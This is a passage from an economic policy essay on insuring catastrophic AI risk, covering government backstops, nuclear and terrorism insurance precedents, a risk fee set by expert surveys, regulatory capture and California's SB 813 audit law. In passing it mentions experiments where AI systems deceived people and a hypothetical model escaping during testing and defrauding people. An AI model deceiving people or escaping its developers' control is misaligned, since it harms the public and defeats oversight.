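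A vice president of the American insurers' trade association objects, in Insurance Journal's *Is a Federal Reinsurance Backstop the Answer to Home Insurance Challenges?* (2026), that the plan does not address the real reasons home insurance is expensive. The objection is strongest where premiums are high because losses are likely, as for a house on a crumbling cliff. Federal borrowing lowers the cost of capital, but it does not make those losses less likely.

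### The Arrow-Lind theorem

Even when the state can borrow cheaply, taxpayers carry the risk. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that carrying it costs taxpayers almost nothing beyond the expected loss if it is spread across enough of them.

Suppose n taxpayers equally share an uncertain cost with variance σ². Each person's share has variance σ²/n², and a cautious person would pay roughly ½aσ²/n² to be rid of that uncertainty, where a measures their dislike of risk. The total across all n taxpayers is ½aσ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Taxpayers still pay the expected loss, so a state with many taxpayers could offer cover at that price, when private investors would want several times as much.

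The theorem assumes that each taxpayer's share of the loss is small compared with their income, and that the loss is unrelated to how the rest of the economy is doing. The table shows what happens when shares become large, using a country of 100 million taxpayers who each earn $50,000 and face a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster. An extra dollar is worth four times as much to a taxpayer whose income halves.

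| Total loss | Taxpayers who share it | Loss for each | Expected loss for each | Most each would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 million | $10,000 | $100 | $125 |
| $10 billion | 100 million | $100 | $1 | $1.002 |
| $2.5 trillion | 100 million | $25,000 | $250 | $495 |
| $4.5 trillion | 100 million | $45,000 | $450 | $4,128 |

Spreading the $10 billion loss among taxpayers works as Arrow and Lind said, cutting the charge for uncertainty from a quarter of the expected loss to almost nothing. But a disaster that takes half of everyone's income can't be spread further, because the country has no more taxpayers to share it. Each taxpayer would pay about twice the expected loss to avoid such a disaster, and about nine times the expected loss to avoid one that takes nine-tenths of everyone's income.

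A smaller loss can also be costly for the state to bear if it comes during a recession. The cost of bearing the risk then depends partly on the covariance between the loss and national income, and that part does not shrink as the number of taxpayers grows. Losses from an AI disaster might well coincide with a fall in national income, since the disaster could cause physical damage and a stock market crash in the same week.

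Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, conclude that the latest evidence makes the theorem difficult to support. They think the risk of a typical public project has a cost, and they include a charge for it in their recommended discount rates. Their report is about valuing public investments, but by the same reasoning, a guarantee that falls due when the country is poorest costs taxpayers more than its expected payout.

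The same reasoning makes prevention more valuable. Freeman and Groom treat pandemic preparedness and measures against large terrorist attacks as a special case and recommend giving their benefits more weight, because they come when people most need them. A government that accepted the review would therefore charge more for insuring a national catastrophe than Arrow and Lind implied, and be willing to spend more to prevent one. It would still have its advantage in borrowing.

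### Nuclear power

The usual model for an AI backstop is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 after private insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurance now covers about the first $500 million of an accident and the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion.

Operators pay toward the $13 billion only after an accident exhausts the first layer. Every operator then owes a contribution for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. With roughly 95 reactors in the country, that comes to about $137 million per reactor.

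The Act caps total liability at the sum of the two private layers. If the damage is greater, it commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public. Descriptions of the Act often call the government the third layer, though the Act does not fix an amount for it to pay or set money aside. Victims of a $100 billion accident could count on about $13.5 billion and would have to persuade Congress to provide the rest.

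In earlier decades the government sold operators an indemnity, a promise to cover their liability, before the industry's shared layer replaced it. Trout notes that officials set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator that trained its staff better or replaced worn valves sooner paid the same as a careless operator with a reactor of the same size.

Trout and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest net revenue. That does not settle whether the scheme subsidizes nuclear power, because anyone who insures a very rare disaster makes money until it happens. The cap on liability also benefits operators in a way that does not appear in the government's accounts, because it shifts losses to the victims or to whoever compensates them. The size of this subsidy depends on the probability of an accident, which nobody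 knows well. If a $100 billion accident had a 1 in 1 million chance each year at each reactor, the $86.5 billion above the cap would be worth $86,500 per reactor each year. At 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $8.65 million.

### Terrorism

The main argument for the terrorism schemes is that a sudden loss of cover can further damage an economy that has just suffered an attack. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for loss of life and property. Insurers then excluded terrorism from their policies, and borrowers could no longer buy the cover their bank loans required. Flights and large construction projects stopped. But Trout and colleagues attribute most of the indirect loss to public fear, so the insurers' withdrawal explains only part of it.

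Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. It was supposed to be temporary, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly, and the 2019 renewal runs to the end of 2027. Under that renewal, the Treasury pays only for attacks it has certified as terrorism, and only if insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The Treasury then pays 80 per cent of the remainder, up to a combined limit of $100 billion a year.

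Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums faces $700 million of claims. It would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The Treasury would pay the other $400 million.

Insurers pay nothing for this protection in advance. After an attack, the Treasury must recover a share of its spending, which depends on the size of the loss, through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. It may choose to recover the rest. The surcharge spreads the bill widely, but businesses pay the same rate regardless of the precautions they took.

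Britain charges in advance for its terrorism backstop through Pool Re, a mutual owned by insurers. Pool Re was set up in 1993, after bombings by the Provisional IRA had driven commercial reinsurers from the market. Insurers pay it premiums for terrorism cover, which have built up a fund, and Pool Re pays the Treasury for a guarantee. If the fund ran out, the Treasury would lend Pool Re money, and Pool Re would repay it from later premiums. Policyholders therefore meet most of the cost over time, and the government mainly supplies credit. In 2018 Pool Re extended its cover to physical damage from cyber terrorism.

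Neither scheme would help with most AI accidents. The American programme can cover a cyberattack if the Treasury certifies it as terrorism, but FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, told the Treasury that most cyber incidents at companies probably could not qualify. Damage to a power grid by an AI agent that no terrorist was directing probably would not qualify either.

In its May 2026 public comment, FDD also argued that Congress meant the terrorism programme to bring back cover that insurers had withdrawn, whereas cyber insurers still sell policies but fear that one event could hit many customers at once. FDD (2025) had earlier supported federal reinsurance, arguing that it would lower insurers' cost of capital and let them sell more policies. AI has both problems, because insurers are adding exclusions and thousands of businesses rely on the same few models. A scheme designed only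 to reverse the exclusions might leave insurers with more correlated risk than they could bear.

### Whether backstops make firms careless

Trout and colleagues call the American terrorism insurance programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. This is plausible, because an insurer that gets free protection above its own share has less reason to avoid covering too many towers in one district, or to charge more for a building that terrorists might target. The programme probably has less effect on the danger itself, since a landlord can install barriers and move tenants but has little influence on whether anyone plans an attack. AI developers have far more control over the risks they create, so free protection could do more harm in their case.

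The nuclear record is more encouraging. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) presents nuclear power as a successful precedent for AI. Insurers carry out their own inspections, and the industry's mutual property insurer also requires its members to join the industry's safety organisation. Reddy, in a short essay on AI insurance, adds that the shared layer of coverage gave every operator a financial stake in the others' safety.

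The shared layer does not seem to have been enough by itself, since it was already in place before Three Mile Island, the accident that led operators to set up the safety organisation. Fear for the industry's future probably motivated them more than the prospect of sharing the cost of an accident. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement was due to insurance. The record does suggest that an industry can be careful even with a backstop and a cap, when inspectors and a strong regulator are present.

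Trout also defends the cap on theoretical grounds. A firm can lose no more than it owns, so its liability is already limited. If the law set a cap well above the firm's assets and required it to insure up to that cap, the firm would pay for more of its risk than it would under unlimited liability without insurance. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make firms more careful, and expects it would mainly reduce AI development.

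In the $1 trillion example, $200 billion of insurance would be just enough to make the $1 billion precaution worthwhile for the firm, if its premiums matched the risk. Private insurers could supply only about a tenth of that, so the argument works only if someone else insures the rest and charges careful developers less.

### A fee for the risk the state carries

Trout's paper on uninsurable risks proposes that the government itself insure AI developers. Every developer that trained a model above a set amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) would have to join an "AI Disaster Insurance Program". The developer would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would indemnify it against disaster. Because there would be no private insurer in between, the developer would face the government's price directly.

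Trout accepts that the fee amounts to a Pigouvian tax, which charges firms for the harm they impose on others. Trout's contribution is a way to estimate that harm. A government department would put a value on each type of disaster and survey experts, including the developers, every year to estimate how likely each type is. The answers would set the scale of fees until the next survey.

People can give careless or dishonest answers to a survey. Trout would therefore pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than respondents predicted.

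Suppose the question is whether a disaster has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year. Respondents predict on average that 20 per cent will say yes, but 40 per cent do. The bonus depends on the logarithm of each answer's actual share divided by its predicted share, so those who said yes score ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, and those who said no score ln(0.6/0.8), or −0.29. Respondents can expect to score higher by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who privately believes the risk is high therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction.

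This avoids one problem with inspections, because developers could reveal what their secret test results imply about risk without handing over the results. But the method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, which may not be accurate, and for a disaster that has never happened they could all be wrong in the same direction. It also works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

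Developers have a further reason to lie, because lower estimates mean lower fees. If officials averaged the answers of 100 respondents, a developer that said zero instead of 1 per cent would reduce the estimated probability by 0.01 percentage points. For a $1 trillion disaster, that would cut its fee by $100 million, so the survey bonus would have to be enormous to outweigh the saving.

Trout would instead leave a developer's own answers out when calculating its fee. Its answers would then affect only its rivals' fees, which would give it a reason to exaggerate the danger. He would also ensure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers, fine those who colluded, and reward whistleblowers. With enough independent respondents, developers who understated or exaggerated the danger would have little effect on the results, but the survey would also gain less from their private knowledge,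 which was the reason for including them.

The fee might also repeat the mistake of the nuclear indemnity. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, and his sample question has experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained on a given amount. A fee set that way would discourage large training runs, but a developer that took the $1 billion precaution would pay as much as one that did not. To reward precautions, the survey would have to cover each developer's safety measures, and the independent experts would need to know what those were. That probably requires the audits and disclosure rules that the survey was partly meant to replace.

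### Returning the money as research funding

Trout would use some of the fees to support safety research, which developers underfund because rivals can copy the results. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, and developers would choose which to support. The government would then top up their contributions through quadratic financing, a formula that favours projects with many backers:

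Total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one developer's contribution. If a single developer gives $9 million, the total is $9 million and the government adds nothing. If three developers give $3 million each, the total is $27 million, of which the government pays $18 million. The government therefore gives a lot to research useful to the whole industry and nothing to research that helps only one company.

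The formula is easy to abuse. A developer that gave $9 million through three supposedly separate companies would also collect $18 million from the government. Rivals could agree to support each other's favourite projects. Trout says the scheme would need defences against both, but agreements would be easy to make because there are only a few frontier developers and they know one another well. Since the developers would also decide which projects received money, they might all prefer research that lowered their fees cheaply and ignore work suggesting that the danger was greater than previously thought.

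### The backstops proposed in 2026

Trout and colleagues proposed a layered scheme in July 2026. Private insurance and an industry mutual would pay first, catastrophe bonds might add some money, and the government would cover losses beyond that. In return, the government could demand security measures, transparency and contributions to a public fund. It could also give insurers summary scores that no private tester could produce, drawn from classified tests of whether models help people build weapons.

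CSIS followed in September with a similar plan for Congress. One possible version has about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS would prepare the law now but collect data on AI incidents first, because Congress needs the data to judge how large a backstop should be. It also wants the law to define which AI failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides. As a warning, it cites the years-long dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack.

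The conditions attached to the cover matter more than its layers. Suppose Congress copied Price-Anderson for five developers, with $500 million of private cover, a $20 billion pool that they funded equally after a disaster, and a cap on liability at $20.5 billion. Before the scheme, the $50 billion firm in the example could have lost everything, so a precaution that halved a 1 per cent risk was worth $250 million to it. Under the scheme, it would lose only its $4 billion share of the pool, so the same precaution would save it $20 million, plus $2.5 million on its premium. The other four developers would gain $80 million between them and might press the firm to take the precaution, but the industry's total gain would be only about a tenth of the precaution's cost.

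If the government also charged the firm for the expected cost of the remaining $979.5 billion, the fee would be about $9.8 billion without the precaution and $4.9 billion with it, so the firm would take the precaution. Making the precaution a condition of the backstop would have the same effect. But a cap with no fee or conditions would leave the firm less careful than it was with no backstop.

CSIS argues that if private insurers can cover the losses, the government backstop it proposes would never pay out and would cost nothing. That is true if the scheme leaves developers' liability intact and pays victims only when the developer's money runs out. But a cap on that liability could increase the danger as soon as it became law, even if the government never paid a claim.

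Support for a backstop comes largely from people who could benefit from one. Insurers and employees of AI companies helped write Trout and colleagues' report, though not all of them endorse every proposal. The CSIS project received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, and the project's paper recommends such verification. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that some industry officials have called for a federal liability backstop, and quotes the head of an AI insurer as saying that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if it were available. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

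Reddy also wants a government backstop, for disasters on the scale of an engineered pandemic, but thinks the approach used for nuclear power depends on conditions that AI does not yet meet. Reactor designs changed slowly enough for insurers to study them, and investigators can trace radiation to the plant that released it. AI models change quickly, and a court might struggle to link a model's answers to a pandemic that began several steps later. Without better safety tests and clearer rules on causation, neither an insurer nor the government could charge each developer according to its risk.

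Some people reject parts of the case. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some in government and the industry oppose shielding developers from liability, because they think the threat of damages makes developers manage risk properly. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some industry figures consider the warnings about AI losses overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance. If the warnings are overblown, a backstop would mostly protect companies that did not need it.

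Trout suggests an expiry date or a gradual increase in the share that private companies bear. The terrorism programme also had an expiry date, but businesses that have come to depend on cheap cover have a strong reason to lobby for renewal, while taxpayers barely notice a guarantee that has not yet cost them anything.

### Where public insurance stops

The federal government could borrow enough to cover a $100 billion accident, but covering a disaster like COVID-19 would be much harder. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from that pandemic at more than $10 trillion for the United States alone, about a third of the country's annual output. A government can spread such a loss over decades only if lenders expect the economy to recover. If the disaster had ruined other countries as well, few might be able to lend.

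A state cannot insure against its own destruction. Trout concedes that governments are as judgment-proof as companies in an existential catastrophe. A government indemnity would then be worthless, and the argument that taxpayers will end up paying anyway would no longer apply.

His fee could still deter developers, because they would pay it before training the model. But officials would have to put a dollar value on extinction. If they valued each of the world's 8 billion people at $10 million and ignored future generations, the fee for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $80 billion. At one in 10,000, it would be $8 trillion, which is more than any developer could pay, so the fee would amount to a ban. Officials who believed the risk estimate could refuse permission for the training run instead, and it would make little sense to charge $8 trillion based on an estimate they doubted.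 The government would do better to put its effort into finding out whether the danger was real and requiring developers to reduce it.

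## The case against new regulation: government failure and its costs

Licences, taxes, compulsory insurance and public backstops all depend on a government to run them well. Critics of new regulation doubt that it would, because officials have limited knowledge, tight budgets and interests of their own. These critics can oppose a remedy even if they accept that the market supplies too little safety. Economists call it government failure when intervention leaves people worse off than the market failure did.

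### Coase on the cost of every remedy

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) discusses a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Most economists of the time followed Arthur Pigou and wanted the government to make the owner pay for the damage, tax the smoke or move the factory. Coase objected that stopping the smoke also harms the owner and the factory's customers, so the task is "to avoid the more serious harm" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes*, 2023). Likewise, a rule that keeps a dangerous AI model off the market harms the people who would have benefited from using it.

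Coase also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the people involved would reach the efficient outcome whoever was liable. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas illustrates this with a railway that damages a farmer's crops. One train a day earns the railway $100 and two earn $150. One planted field earns the farmer $150 and two earn $160, but each train destroys $60 of crops in each field. One train and one field give the highest combined earnings after crop damage, $190. If the railway does not have to pay for damage, it prefers to run two trains, which would leave the farmer with $30 from one field. The farmer can pay it $51 to run only one, which leaves the farmer with $39 and the railway with $151, so both are better off. If the railway has to pay for damage, it can instead pay the farmer an extra $11 to plant only one field.

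A frontier developer cannot bargain like this with everyone a disaster might harm, and it cannot bargain at all with people not yet born. Coase knew that bargaining is costly, and his more lasting point is that every other remedy is costly too, including lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that only about half of the money American courts award for injuries reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

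In a 1988 essay excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Coase considered what follows if the government is "ignorant, subject to pressure, and corrupt". He thought an externality might still justify intervention, but that this depends on the costs in each case, and that economic theory alone cannot settle it.

### Demsetz on comparing reality with an ideal

Harold Demsetz made a similar point in 1969 against Kenneth Arrow, who helped prove the theorem about spreading risk among taxpayers. According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, Arrow had shown how a free market might produce too little innovation and then assumed that the government would do better. Demsetz conceded that an ideal government might, but said Arrow had not shown that an actual one would. He called Arrow's method the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare real institutions with each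 other.

The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes Demsetz's names for three mistakes that this method encourages. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to conclude from the market's faults that a government would do better. The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore what an improvement would cost, as when someone treats the lack of catastrophe insurance as waste without asking what it would cost to hold the capital to back it. The "people could be different" fallacy is to call a result inefficient because it falls short of what unselfish people would achieve, such as people who stay just as careful after buying insurance.

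Demsetz's comparison can favour regulation even when officials are poor judges of safety. In the $1 trillion example, the $1 billion precaution was worth $5 billion to society. If the precaution officials require has only a 1 in 4 chance of working, its expected benefit is $1.25 billion, still slightly more than its cost. But if the rule also holds back a system worth $20 billion a year to its users, even a one-month delay costs another $1.7 billion and makes the rule a mistake.

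### Stigler on who gets the rules they want

Officials might also make bad rules under pressure from industry. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors might be worth millions to each established firm and cost each voter only a few dollars, so the firms lobby for it and voters do not notice. Stigler expected industries to seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitutes and help with fixing prices. A licensing requirement for frontier AI could keep out new competitors, and limits on models that anyone can download could restrict a substitute for established firms' products.

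Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although economists now associate the idea with it. Later writers have mostly softened the claim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman thinks that rules that improve health or safety on balance can still protect large firms. Established drug companies can afford the trials that American regulators require much more easily than small ones can, and many small banks closed because of the cost of the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) says that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses.

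Ball, who was a fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center when he wrote, worries less about lobbying by AI developers than about lobbying by groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. He observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. A single AI regulator would give all the threatened groups one place to lobby. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Such a rule would look like a safety measure, but the public would pay for it through higher prices.

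### How these failures might affect AI

Officials know less than developers about the systems they would regulate, and Ball doubts they would catch up. He expects that overseeing advanced AI will require advanced AI, which government agencies tend to adopt late. Funding is another obstacle. The American bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has had support from both parties, but Congress has not given it enough money, and its computers are outdated.

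AI rules also go out of date quickly. Lawmakers often define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Ball points out that several such definitions missed the first reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to further training after the main stage. The same definitions will cover more small companies as computing gets cheaper. He estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, so one that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in two years. He would rather regulate companies than models, which solves part of the problem, but someone still has to decide which companies the rules cover.

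Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms because much of the work is the same regardless of size. The 2023 British assessment estimated that EU-style rules would cost about £7.6 billion over ten years. If the roughly 176,000 businesses it expected to comply bore the whole cost, they would pay an average of about £43,000 each. That amount would be negligible for a company with billions in revenue but could wipe out a year's profit at a company with five employees. A law limited to the largest developers, as California's SB 53 mostly is, avoids much of this cost.

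Overlapping rules add to the cost of regulation. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed California's 2026 auditing laws partly because they might create a separate set of rules for one state. OpenAI supported the laws and called for mandatory national requirements. Stigler would have predicted that a leading company would welcome rules its smaller competitors might struggle to meet. But a company that sincerely feared an accident, or wanted one set of rules instead of fifty, would have taken the same position.

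Delay may be the most harmful effect of regulation, and it is the hardest to see. If a medical AI would save 100,000 lives a year, six months of extra review would lead to 50,000 deaths. Nobody could identify the people who died because of the delay, whereas the victims of an unsafe product can be identified and can sue. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving something dangerous than from holding back something useful. The 100,000 figure is hypothetical, though, and estimates of the lives AI will save are as speculative as estimates of the deaths it might cause. A delay to the next frontier model would also leave many uses of AI unaffected, since hospitals, for example, could keep using existing models.

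### When nobody knows the probability

Critics also object that the market-failure test, which is supposed to rule out some interventions, fails to do so for catastrophes. A disaster that harmed outsiders would be an externality, so anyone who fears a technology can claim that its market has failed, and without a reliable probability of disaster, nobody can prove the claim wrong.

The switching-value method does not settle the matter, because supporters of a rule can always assume a loss large enough to justify it. A rule that costs $1 billion breaks even if it cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 1 in 1,000, but if the feared loss is $1,000 trillion, a cut of 1 in a million is enough. Experience cannot rule out such small probabilities. Even 300 releases of frontier models without a catastrophe would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk per release was below about 1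 in 100.

In *California's AI Contradiction*, R Street, a free-market research group in Washington, accuses California's governor, Gavin Newsom, of abandoning his own standard of proof for regulation. When he vetoed the frontier AI bill SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom said that regulation should rest on empirical evidence and science. R Street argues that an executive order he signed about 18 months later imposed strict requirements without such a basis.

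Arguments about how a disaster would happen can still separate strong fears from weak ones. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. AI has no comparable natural record, and its critics can point to experiments in which AI systems deceived people or showed abilities their developers had not expected. Those experiments do not establish how likely a disaster is, but they do indicate that the dangers of AI are not purely imaginary.

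The objection is stronger against expensive rules than cheap ones. A duty to report accidents costs little and would help officials learn whether the danger is real. A ban or a long delay needs much stronger evidence, because it could cost a great deal even if the feared disaster was never possible.

### The disputed record of nuclear power

Nuclear power is the critics' main example of caution that may have led to deaths. According to figures compiled by Our World in Data, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and gas causes about 3. Nuclear power causes about 0.03, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A one-gigawatt reactor produces roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so generating the same electricity from coal causes about 200 more deaths a year, and generating it from gas causes about 24 more. *Prevented Mortality and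 Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009.

The number of reactors that regulation prevented is much less certain. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and then ordered no more for about thirty years. Many of the cancellations came before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, after which regulators tightened their rules. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large projects expensive, so some of these reactors would have been cancelled under any rules.

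The evidence on nuclear construction costs is similarly mixed. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose rapidly in the United States but much less in several other countries, and fell in South Korea, which repeatedly built standard designs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that the cost of an American containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explained only part of that increase, and falling productivity on building sites also contributed.

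The evidence is clearer for Germany, which shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths due to air pollution. Germany made a political choice to close working reactors, so the case shows the harm excessive caution can do, but it is weak evidence about ordinary safety standards.

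The deaths from coal also count against governments that regulated too little. Coal plants could pollute without paying for most of the harm, which made coal look cheaper than nuclear power. A government that had charged for that pollution might have kept its strict reactor standards and still got more reactors. Officials regulating AI should likewise consider what people will use in place of the systems they restrict, because strict rules for careful developers could increase the danger if they move work to careless ones.

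### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Supporters of regulation reply that regulating too strictly is a less serious mistake than regulating too little, because a government can repeal a rule but nobody can undo an extinction. Waiting also has value while researchers are learning about a danger, because a later decision can use what they discover.

They add that the harm from delay is limited, even when it is large. Suppose delaying advanced AI by a year would cause a million deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, in expectation, if it cut the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. For a catastrophe that killed 10 million people, it would have to cut the probability by more than 10 percentage points. The reply is therefore strong for existential risk but weak for most smaller disasters. It also assumes that delay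 reduces the risk, which it might not if developers in other countries used the year to catch up.

Repeal is also harder than the reply implies. Firms that benefit from a rule will lobby to keep it, as Stigler's theory predicts, and repeal alone does not restore the suppliers and skilled workers that an industry loses when it stops building for thirty years. An expiry date seems to be only a partial remedy, since Congress has repeatedly renewed the American terrorism insurance programme instead of letting it expire.

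The usual reply to Stigler is that capture depends on how a government designs its regulator. Lawmakers could bar officials from moving straight into jobs at the companies they supervise, publish all lobbying contacts, or exempt small firms. Some economists and lawyers would go further and end the government's monopoly on regulation.

### Licensed private overseers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that developers buy regulation from competing private firms or nonprofits. The government would set the required results, license private regulators that could achieve them, and require each developer to hire one. The regulators would choose the methods and compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the scheme would cover. They published an earlier version as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

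They use biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed company to red-team its models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. An expert group would license companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins, and would raise its requirements as methods improved. Because the testing companies could earn money from better tests, investors would have a reason to fund them, and engineers could earn private-sector salaries while working on safety.

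The proposal could also reduce the cost of conflicting national rules. Each country would decide which private regulators to license, so a developer could choose one licensed in every country where it wanted to operate. The United States and China would not need to agree on a standard.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might go easy on developers to win their business, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The government might also neglect its own oversight role. Officials who oversaw Boeing had too little funding to check the company's certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed. And if only two or three companies build a type of AI, they may be too few to support several competing regulators, which is a serious problem at the frontier.

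Regulators of catastrophic risk are also hard to evaluate. A government can judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but a lax AI regulator and a strict one would both have a record of zero catastrophes until the first one happened. Officials would have to judge the quality of the tests instead, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to find outside government.

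Ball builds on this proposal but makes participation voluntary. A public commission would license private bodies, which would set safety standards and audit developers every year. A certified developer could not be sued over harm users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own use of a model, for example if one escaped during testing and defrauded people.

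Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent overseer's licence, to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient overseer. All of that overseer's clients would then lose their protection from lawsuits, so each developer would have a reason to avoid an overseer that was lax with others. The threat is less credible if most of the industry uses the same overseer, because the commission might hesitate to expose every leading developer to lawsuits at once.

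The protection also removes an incentive to take precautions. In the $1 trillion example, the $50 billion firm valued the precaution at $0.25 billion because it might otherwise lose everything in court. If the disaster came from a user's misuse, a certified firm would owe nothing and would value the precaution at zero. Its safety would then depend on whether the overseer required the precaution. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million, which would keep the firm's incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

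### What California enacted

California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, began as something close to Ball's plan. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, the nonprofit where Ball was a fellow. In January 2026 the bill would still have created a state commission for AI standards. According to a summary in LegiPlex's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, an earlier version would have had courts presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care.

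The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces, omits both the commission and the presumption. An existing state agency will designate "independent verification organisations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues a developer, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

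| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| What a developer gains | Permission to operate | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse | An audit that a court may consider |
| Who sets the standards | Government sets results, private regulators choose methods | Private bodies that a public commission licenses | Auditors propose methods, a state agency sets criteria for auditors |
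| What a negligent overseer risks | Its licence | Its licence and its clients' legal protection | Its designation |

SB 813 therefore imposes few of the costs that critics of regulation fear, but it also gives a careless developer little reason to change. The developers most likely to volunteer for an audit are those that expect to pass. An auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The company could still switch auditors the following year, so the problem with the credit-rating agencies remains. Auditors must report their methods and funding changes to the legislature each year, but they need not report what they found.

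Starting in 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. It also bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. These rules address imperfect information by helping customers and courts judge an audit's quality, but they do not require developers to commission audits.

That may change. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Newsom signed a further order on 18 September that moved the deadline for the designation criteria up from January 2028 to May 2027. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether auditors should work inside frontier companies, whether they should check the safety plans SB 53 requires, and whether the state should verify a "kill switch" for frontier models. Compulsory checks of those plans would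 bring California closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, and the state would then need enough of its own experts to tell good auditors from lenient ones.

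## The case from fairness: who gains and who bears the risk

Supporters and critics of regulation mostly argue about whether a rule would do more good than harm in total. Some people think it matters more who gains and who loses. For them, the best reason to regulate a catastrophic risk is that some people profit from it while others bear the danger, which they consider unfair even if the profits exceed the expected harm.

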